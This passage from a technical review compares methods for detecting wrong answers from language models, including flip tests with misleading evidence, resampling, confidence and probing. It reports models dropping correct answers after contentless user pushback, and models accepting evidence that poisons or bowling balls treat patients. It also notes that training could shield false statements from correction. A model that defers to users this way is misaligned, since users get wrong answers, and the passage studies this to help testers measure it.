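If flips are used to detect errors, every flip in these experiments is a false alarm, because the original answer was right. Xu and colleagues read the same flips as evidence that the model's knowledge is brittle. Both readings are correct, since an answer can be right and still easy to change. The experiments don't show how well flips detect errors, which also depends on how often wrong answers flip under the same pressure.

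A training experiment supports the idea of brittle knowledge. The researchers chose 100 facts that Qwen2.5 32B did not know and taught them to it in different ways. Training on many rewordings of each question and answer raised accuracy to 92.4%, but accuracy fell to 30.9% under interference. They then trained a copy of that model to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came before the question. The copy was about as accurate without interference (93.0%) but much harder to mislead (60.6% with interference). The method would also work on false statements, and Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to protect such statements from correction. A competing-answer test would then miss those errors.

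A flip on a true answer is a useful finding if the model will read unchecked documents, such as web pages or emails, because it shows that users may not get the right answer after the model reads them. Even genuine documents can cause such flips. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, gave four models sentences that a search program had picked from real documents about each question. Sentences that did not contain the answer made the models abandon up to 70% of their right answers. Testers should use the kind of documents the model will read in practice and report the share of right answers lost as a separate result.

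### Deference to the user

A model may also drop a right answer because the user seems to disagree with it. Tran separated this effect from the effect of naming an alternative answer. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong, and then received one of several follow-up messages in the same conversation.

| Follow-up message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
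|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement, with a request to answer again | 8 | 2 |
| A challenge that names no other answer | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, with no challenge | 77 | 1 |
| A challenge that names a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| A challenge that names the right answer | 15 | 65 |

The challenge without an alternative gave the model no information about the question, but the model still abandoned 60% of its right answers. The effects of a challenge and a wrong answer did not add up, since a wrong answer made the model abandon fewer right answers with a challenge than without one.

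Models differ greatly in how often they give in to pushback, even on questions they consistently answer correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in either order. Pushback without any content then flipped 38.6% of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% from Mistral 7B and 0.8% from Gemma 2 9B.

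The amount of room a model has to reply matters as well. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of their replies. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice exam questions:

| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
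| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With short replies, the model changed right and wrong answers at similar rates, so a change did little to distinguish them. As a test for wrong answers, a single change had an AUROC of about 0.52 with short replies and 0.65 with long ones. These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise both. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers in replies that hit the limit, compared with 12.4% in complete replies.

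Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge improves accuracy overall. If c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons, the challenge helps when

initial accuracy < c / (c + k).

For Qwen3 4B with long replies, the limit is 43.2 / 56.8, or 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, below the limit, so the challenge raised its accuracy. On a set of science questions, OLMo 2 7B had a limit of 74.2% and an initial accuracy of 76.6%. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 1.2 points, though the sample was too small to rule out a gain. Accepting a model's revised answers is riskier when the model is already more accurate.

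Uncertainty doesn't explain all of this deference. Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. A tester can recognise deference when the model drops answers it certainly knows, or when a challenge that offers no alternative answer changes nearly as many answers as misleading evidence does. Apologies are a less reliable sign. OLMo 2 opened 80% of its longer replies by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

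The best adjustment is to avoid challenging the model. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024), the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a much older model, fell from about 70% to 45% after "Are you sure?", but repeating the question caused no such drop. Asking again in a fresh conversation also avoids a challenge, because there is no earlier answer to dispute. The tester can also attribute the evidence to a document instead of the user, and should leave room for a full reply. Instructions may not help. When Lee told Qwen3 4B not to change its answer without a reason, the effect was too small to measure.

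### Facts that may have changed

Sometimes the model is right to change its answer. Suppose a tester asks who directs the museum that owns Brandauer's landscapes, and the model correctly names the director. The tester then asks again, this time including a fake press release, dated last month, that announces a successor. The model can't detect that the release is fake, and museums do appoint new directors.

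The prior-odds rule explains why such answers flip easily. If the model assigned a 95% probability to the director when its training ended, and directors have a 15% chance of leaving each year, that probability should fall to 0.95 × 0.85², or about 0.69, after two years. A flip is then due more to the time elapsed than to any weakness in what the model learned.

When this is the cause, the flips cluster on questions about current office-holders, prices, records and laws. The answers may also include a warning that the model's information could be out of date. To check this, a tester can give the same evidence a date before the model's training ended. If the flips mostly disappear, they probably happened because the evidence could have reflected a change after training.

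The simplest way to handle answers that change is to put a date in the question. For their main dataset, Xu and colleagues changed questions such as "Who is the CEO?" to ask about a particular company in a particular year. For questions about the present, searching for recent sources will be more useful than a competing-answer test.

Even on a fixed fact, a reader should give some weight to a source that is usually right. On questions with two options, a tester can tell the model how accurate the source is, as Kumaran and colleagues did, and count a changed answer as a sign of overreaction only if an ideal reasoner would not have made the change.

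### Questions with several right answers

A question with more than one right answer can also cause false alarms if the tester fails to screen it out. For example, a model may say that Newton invented calculus, then switch to Leibniz, whom historians also credit, after reading a passage about Leibniz.

When a question has more than one right answer, the model usually flips to several different answers that are all correct, and it often keeps the old answer and adds the new one. A tester who suspects that a question is like this can ask the model in a separate conversation whether both answers could be right. If it accepts both, the flip shouldn't count against the original answer. For later runs, the tester can narrow the question so that it has one right answer, for example by asking who published the first paper on calculus, in 1684 (Leibniz).

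### Tasks that call for following the text

When the task is to report what a text supports, the model should change its answer to match the text. Medicine is a difficult case, because a model that summarises clinical trials should follow the evidence but also detect when the evidence is absurd.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a dataset called MedCounterFact to study this conflict. They started with 203 questions that compare two treatments, along with reports of the trials that answer them. In both the question and the reports, they replaced one treatment with something else:

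- a made-up word, such as "blirbex";
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball;
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin.

They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that the effect was uncertain. The evidence adherence rate is the share of a model's answers that match the conclusion experts drew from the original trials. A high rate on the altered trials means the model treated the replacement as a real treatment.

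Without the trial reports, the models chose "Uncertain" more often for the replacements than for real treatments, but when given the reports, they followed the evidence about as readily for poisons and bowling balls as for real drugs. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little, as replacing the real treatment then raised the share of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Telling them they were experienced clinicians made no difference.

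The models rarely objected in their written reasoning either. With evidence in the prompt, up to 80% of replies about poisons showed no sign that anything was wrong. Some models explained the problem away, and one suggested that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, absorbable material.

MedCounterFact is not a competing-answer test, because the question changes along with the evidence. But a tester who used similar prompts would see many right answers change and might conclude that the model doesn't know mustard gas is poisonous. The models were more doubtful without the reports, which suggests that they had some relevant knowledge and set it aside for the task.

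Although an absurd competing answer is normally a poor choice, it can help show whether a model changes its right answers because of the task or because it is uncertain about them. If the model accepts the absurd answer as readily as a plausible one, the task is probably the cause. Replies that cite the supplied text without questioning it also suggest this.

To adjust for this, a tester can remove phrases such as "given these studies" and ask about the world directly. The tester can also ask two questions, one about what the text reports and one about whether it is true, and use only the second for the flip rate. Neither method is certain to work. Mo and colleagues tried two similar remedies on two small models. One was to add warnings from another model about implausible evidence, and the other was to remind the tested model of the answer it had given from memory. Both made the models somewhat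 more aware of the problem and slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the evidence.

If the finished system is meant to summarise supplied documents, a flip rate is the wrong measure of its errors. The tester should check whether its answers match the documents and, separately, whether it objects to claims that no reader should accept, such as a trial's finding that heroin improves patients' health. Mo and colleagues leave open when a system should follow its documents and when it should object, so whoever is responsible for the system has to decide this before testing begins.

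## Checking the test against other detectors before relying on it

A flip rate is worth measuring only if it finds errors that simpler methods miss. Stated confidence takes at most one extra request, and resampling needs no misleading evidence, so testers should first run their own trial of both on the same questions. Published results give little guidance. Jawad and Caragea compared the AUROCs of CaliDist and resampling, but only for one small model on questions with fixed options, and with unequal numbers of calls.

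### A trial in five steps

1. Collect questions with reference answers from the intended use.
2. Run the competing-answer test and its rivals on all of them, with the same number of calls per question.
3. Compare their AUROCs.
4. Choose a threshold on one part of the questions and report the errors on another part.
5. Check whether flips add anything to the original confidence.

In step 1, the number of wrong answers limits the precision of the results. With 40 wrong and 160 right answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.80. With 200 wrong and 800 right, the interval narrows to about 0.66 to 0.74. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors on datasets of 30 to 200 questions. On every dataset, the best detector's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other detector's, so small trials can rule out a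 poor method but rarely identify the best one.

For step 2, suppose the test uses one call for the original answer, one to list competing answers, four to re-ask with misleading evidence and four to re-ask with neutral text. That makes ten calls, so resampling should get ten samples. If a model writes the misleading documents, those calls count too. Long documents also increase the computation per call, so the tester should report tokens or running time along with the number of calls.

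Each of the other detectors should also run at settings that suit it. Pawar and colleagues found that their combined detectors had an average AUROC of 0.700 on ambiguous questions at temperature 0.5, but only 0.461 at 1.2. On questions that require facts from several articles, the same detectors did best at 1.2.

Related questions should stay together when the tester divides the data in step 4. *When the Wrong Key Wins* shows why, using questions about scientists, several of which concerned the same person. A classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity had an AUROC 14 to 18 points higher when questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test data. The testing procedure also differed in another way, so the overlap may not explain the whole gain. A single flip-rate threshold can benefit less from such overlap than a trained classifier can, but all the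 questions about Ilse Brandauer should still go into the same part.

### What a threshold does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the test flags 70% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. It flags 140 wrong and 200 right answers, 340 in total, so 41% of the flagged answers are wrong. It passes 660 answers, of which 60 (9.1%) are wrong. The table shows how these figures change if the model makes fewer or more errors but the test still flags the same percentages of wrong and right answers.

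| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Wrong answers among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 272 | 13% | 15 of 728 (2.1%) |
| 200 | 340 | 41% | 60 of 660 (9.1%) |
| 800 | 610 | 92% | 240 of 390 (62%) |

When 50 answers are wrong, a reviewer has to check nearly eight flagged answers to find one error. When 800 are wrong, most of the answers that pass the test are wrong. The test's AUROC is 0.725 in all three cases if the tester uses the flag alone as the score.

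If the test flags 70% of wrong answers and 25% of correct ones, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.70/0.25, or 2.8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.30/0.75, or 0.4. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. A flag raises them to 0.7, a probability of 41%, and a pass lowers them to 0.1, a probability of 9.1%. A tester who knows roughly how often a model errs in a new use can repeat this calculation, but the 70% and 25% may also change, for instance if more of the errors are stable.

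The right threshold depends on how many answers people have time to check. Pawar and colleagues set limits, from 1% to 15%, on the share of correct answers that a detector could wrongly flag, and measured how many errors it caught within each limit. When they raised the limit from 5% to 15%, the detector caught many more errors on three datasets, including one of questions about finance and law, but almost no more on two others.

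A flip rate from four re-asks has only five possible values, so there may be no threshold that flags a chosen share of right answers. If 25% of right answers flip at least twice and 8% flip at least three times, no threshold will flag exactly 15% of them. Re-asking more times or combining the flip rate with a confidence score would help.

The tester should measure the threshold's error rates on questions that were not used to choose it. If someone tries ten thresholds and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. The same applies to choosing between forms of misleading evidence or ways of scoring refusals.

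### Whether flips add anything to confidence

A flip rate can have a good AUROC and still add nothing to other detectors. In a hypothetical trial, a tester groups 200 answers by the model's original confidence.

| Original confidence | Wrong answers that flip | Right answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Low | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All answers | 52 of 80 (65%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |

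Overall, wrong answers change more than twice as often as right ones when conflicting alternatives are put in the context. But among answers with similar confidence, right and wrong answers change equally often, so a tester who already had the confidence scores would learn nothing more about which answers are wrong by running the test.

With real data, the tester can fit the logistic regression

log odds of error = a + b × confidence + c × flip rate

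on one part of the questions, fit it again without the flip rate, and compare the two AUROCs on the other part. If the model's service doesn't report probabilities, the share of agreeing samples can stand in for confidence. If the flip rate doesn't raise the AUROC, the re-asks aren't worth paying for as a way to find errors.

### What resampling and confidence achieve

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to code. The main comparison used four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with five samples per question for the detectors that need them. The table gives average AUROCs on the eight question-answering datasets for six of these detectors.

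| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Resampling: do other samples contradict the answer? | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Resampling: semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probability of "False" when asked if the answer is true | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
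| Trained classifier on internal activity | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples generally works better than asking the model to state its confidence. Across all task types, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58 with Llama 3.2 3B, while three resampling methods scored 0.68 to 0.69. But with the two Qwen models, the difference almost disappeared on question answering.

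The fourth row is more important for a tester who can see token probabilities. The average token probability matched or beat the resampling methods on question answering with all four models, and it needs only the original answer, so a competing-answer test that takes ten calls should have to beat it. Li and colleagues also found that resampling was more competitive on reasoning and code, so the extra computation is easier to justify there.

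The classifier in the last row had a large advantage because it learned from labelled answers in 60% of each dataset. It also needs access to the model's internal activity. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were right, so some labels may be wrong.

Newer models can be harder to check by resampling. Pawar and colleagues drew 10 samples per question from GPT-5.4 (20 for a task on reading handwritten cheques). Semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.62 on the seven datasets. Across their experiments, all the samples had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, so semantic entropy scored those answers zero.

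Pawar and colleagues also scored the same samples by averaging the log probability of the tokens in each one and measuring how much this average varied between samples. With GPT-5.4, this score had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81, higher than semantic entropy on every dataset. A model can therefore repeat an answer while its confidence in that answer varies.

### Why a combined score can look too good

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 measurements of Mistral 7B's behaviour, including the agreement between samples, the effect of rewording the question, and whether a direct answer matched one given after written reasoning. A classifier trained on labelled answers turned these measurements into a risk score. On seven pooled datasets, it had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for another resampling method, but the results were much weaker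 within each dataset.

| Dataset | Type of question | Answers labelled wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 41% | 0.75 |
| PopQA | Facts about famous and obscure subjects | 72% | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 30% | 0.65 |
| MuSiQue | Several facts combined | 85% | 0.65 |
| Natural Questions | Questions from web searches | 81% | 0.58 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Includes questions with no answer | 85% | 0.56 |
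| BoolQ | Yes or no | 27% | 0.54 |

Much of BEACON's pooled score may come from its classifier recognising types of question. A detector that ignored the answers and scored each question by its dataset's error rate would reach a pooled AUROC of about 0.78, based on the dataset sizes and error rates in the paper. Bera and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately for each dataset, which would remove some but not all of the clues to question type. The classifiers for single datasets also had less training data, which could account for part of the drop.

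The same problem affects their comparison of different numbers of calls. A version with 5 calls had a pooled AUROC of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.79 for 30 calls. But the dataset alone is enough for 0.78, so this is little evidence of how many calls it takes to recognise a wrong answer.

On yes-or-no questions, BEACON did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54 that varied by about 0.04 between parts of the data. Bera and colleagues think two possible answers leave too little room for uncertainty to show up as different meanings. A competing-answer test has a similar difficulty on these questions because there is only one alternative to try. Testers should report results for yes-or-no questions separately, and do the same for any subject with an unusually high or low error rate.

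The labels are another weakness. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as right if software rated it at least 0.85 similar in meaning to a reference answer. Such software can rate "Brandauer was born in 1892" and "Brandauer was born in 1887" as very similar, although only one can be true. A tester who labels answers automatically should check a sample by hand.

The comparisons by Li et al., Pawar et al. and Bera et al. did not include competing-answer tests, so they don't show how such a test would rank against resampling with the same number of calls, or whether it would catch wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample.

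### Comparing confidence in true and false statements

Other detectors test an answer's stability in different ways. Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, has a language model write subtly false versions of a statement. These change a name, a date, a number or a causal link, as in "World War II ended in 1944". The model then gives its confidence in the original statement s and in each of k altered versions c:

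sensitivity(s) = (1/k) × Σ |confidence in s − confidence in c|.

Low sensitivity is the warning sign because it means the model is about equally confident in different versions. Like DINCO, the method compares the model's confidence in different answers instead of counting how often its answer changes.

The formula is flawed because it ignores the direction of the difference. A model that gives its own statement 20% confidence and an altered version 90% gets a sensitivity of 0.70, as if it were much more confident in the original. Feng's examples are also confusing because the false statements that the method supposedly caught have sensitivities of 0.64 to 0.72. The paper describes one of them, about the length of the Nile, as showing "minimal sensitivity", but its score is 0.72 out of a maximum of 1.

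Feng reports an F1 score of 0.816 for counterfactual probing, compared with 0.786 for resampling and 0.721 for stated confidence. F1 combines the share of errors that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The main test used 100 answers from TruthfulQA, half of them misleading. Counterfactual probing and resampling would each catch about 40 of the 50 errors, and resampling would raise about four more false alarms.

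The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. Catching 80% of the errors with 83.3% of flags correct would give an accuracy of 82% on a balanced set, but Feng reports 85%. Feng also adjusted the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA and does not give an AUROC. The lead over resampling is so small that it could easily disappear in a new trial.

### Removing words from the question

*When the Wrong Key Wins* removes words from the prompt, whereas a competing-answer test adds text. In the paper's main example, a model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. The researchers suggest that the model connects the record label more strongly with Clapton. If so, removing the label from the question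 should let the other clue decide the answer.

The method works as follows:

1. Take the model's answer and one alternative, and measure how strongly the model prefers its answer.
2. Blank out the question two words at a time, and measure how each gap changes that preference.
3. Delete the two words with the largest effect, and repeat step 2 on the shortened question.
4. Give the results, along with measurements of the model's internal activity, to a classifier trained on labelled answers.

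The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. In ScientistQA, the model must choose which of two scientists fits a description. The second column covers only questions where a separate check showed that the model knew the relevant facts. The evidence checker is a program that compares how well a text supports the two candidates. On ScientistQA, it had access to full profiles of the scientists.

| Detector | ScientistQA, all | ScientistQA, facts known | TriviaQA | School arithmetic |
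|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing words | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Resampling (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Evidence checker | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The evidence checker did best where it had the profiles, and the researchers recommend direct checking whenever reliable evidence is available. Its AUROC on the full ScientistQA set was 0.99 when it compared the support for both candidate answers, but 0.81 when it used only the support for the model's own answer. The conditions for this comparison were unusually favourable because the alternative was always the right answer when the model was wrong.

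The word-removal method had the same advantage on ScientistQA and TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 when the researchers removed the alternative, though this comparison used a slightly different set of answers. The researchers' explanation also fits TriviaQA less well, because the method is supposed to catch errors caused by distracting clues, and they counted only 11% of the TriviaQA errors as that kind.

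The paper's version of step 5 of the trial shows how easily such a check can mislead. On the ScientistQA questions with known facts, the model's original preference alone had an AUROC of 0.65, and the full detector reached 0.91. But the full detector also uses the model's internal activity when no words are removed. When both versions had this information, removing words raised the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.91. The gain was larger for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.76 to 0.85, and for questions on subjects outside the training data. A tester should likewise give both versions of a regression the same information apart from the flips.

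Removing words requires about 74 altered prompts per question and access to the model's internals, so it is unsuitable for most commercial services. It also needs a question with several clues, unlike "In what year was Ilse Brandauer born?", which has almost nothing to remove.

### Adding noise after the reasoning

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, worked with models that write out their reasoning before answering. They left the written reasoning unchanged, added random noise to the model's internal state at the end of it, and had the model answer again from that altered state. They did this six times per question and recorded which new answers agreed with the original.

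The researchers used these results to train a small add-on that transforms the model's internal record of an answer, so that records of agreeing answers end up close together and those of disagreeing answers far apart. This training needs no reference answers. A detector can then score a new answer from its transformed record without adding noise or drawing more samples.

With Qwen3 8B, one such detector had an AUROC of 0.87 on TruthfulQA, against 0.67 for the same detector without the add-on and 0.66 for semantic entropy. On school arithmetic it had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.73 for semantic entropy. The noise seems to matter, since training instead on answers produced after rewording the reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.50 on TruthfulQA, which is no better than chance.

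Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the detector's error rate:

error rate ≤ C × (1 − η) + e.

Here C is a constant and η is the chance that the add-on places an agreeing answer closer to the original than a disagreeing one. The last term, e, is the lowest error rate possible when using only exact knowledge of how stable each answer is. Better training can shrink the first term but not e. If a model's wrong answers are as stable as its right ones, e is large and the guarantee is weak. Stable errors limit flip rates in the same way.

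To check that stability is informative, the researchers used the share of agreeing answers directly as a score on school arithmetic, and it classified 80.7% of answers correctly. This accuracy is hard to interpret without the model's error rate, because if a model solves 90% of the problems, labeling every answer correct is 90% accurate. The method also needs access to internal states, so it works only with open models.

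### Choosing a method

If reliable documents on the subject exist, the best choice is to retrieve them and check the answer against them. This can expose an error that the model repeats every time, which methods that measure consistency cannot do reliably. Competing answers also help with the search, because a tester who looks for support for both 1884 and 1892 is more likely to find the document that contradicts the model. Real searches will do worse than the evidence checker did with complete profiles, since they may return the wrong page or nothing.

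Without such documents, the useful check that takes the least computation is the probability of the original answer, if the service reports it. Resampling is a sensible next step when a model's answers vary. It is also sensible for calculations, where it did better than removing words. It helps little if a trial shows that the model repeats most of its wrong answers.

A competing-answer test makes sense for open factual questions with a single answer, when resampling gives the same answer every time and no good source is available. A trial must also show that wrong answers change more often than right ones at the same level of confidence. The test also suits systems that will read unchecked documents. It is a poor choice for yes-or-no questions, facts that may have changed since training, and models that accept almost any claim in the prompt.

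With a few hundred labelled questions, a tester can combine these scores. One way to reduce the number of calls is to run the competing-answer test only when all the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues tried a similar two-stage design, with token probabilities as the second stage. Their design came first in 3 of 26 comparisons, while a classifier that used both kinds of score for every question came first or tied in 11. With GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, the two-stage design had an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. A regression on all the scores is therefore the better starting point. If dropping the flip rate from the regression makes no difference on new questions, the tester can use those calls to search for evidence instead.
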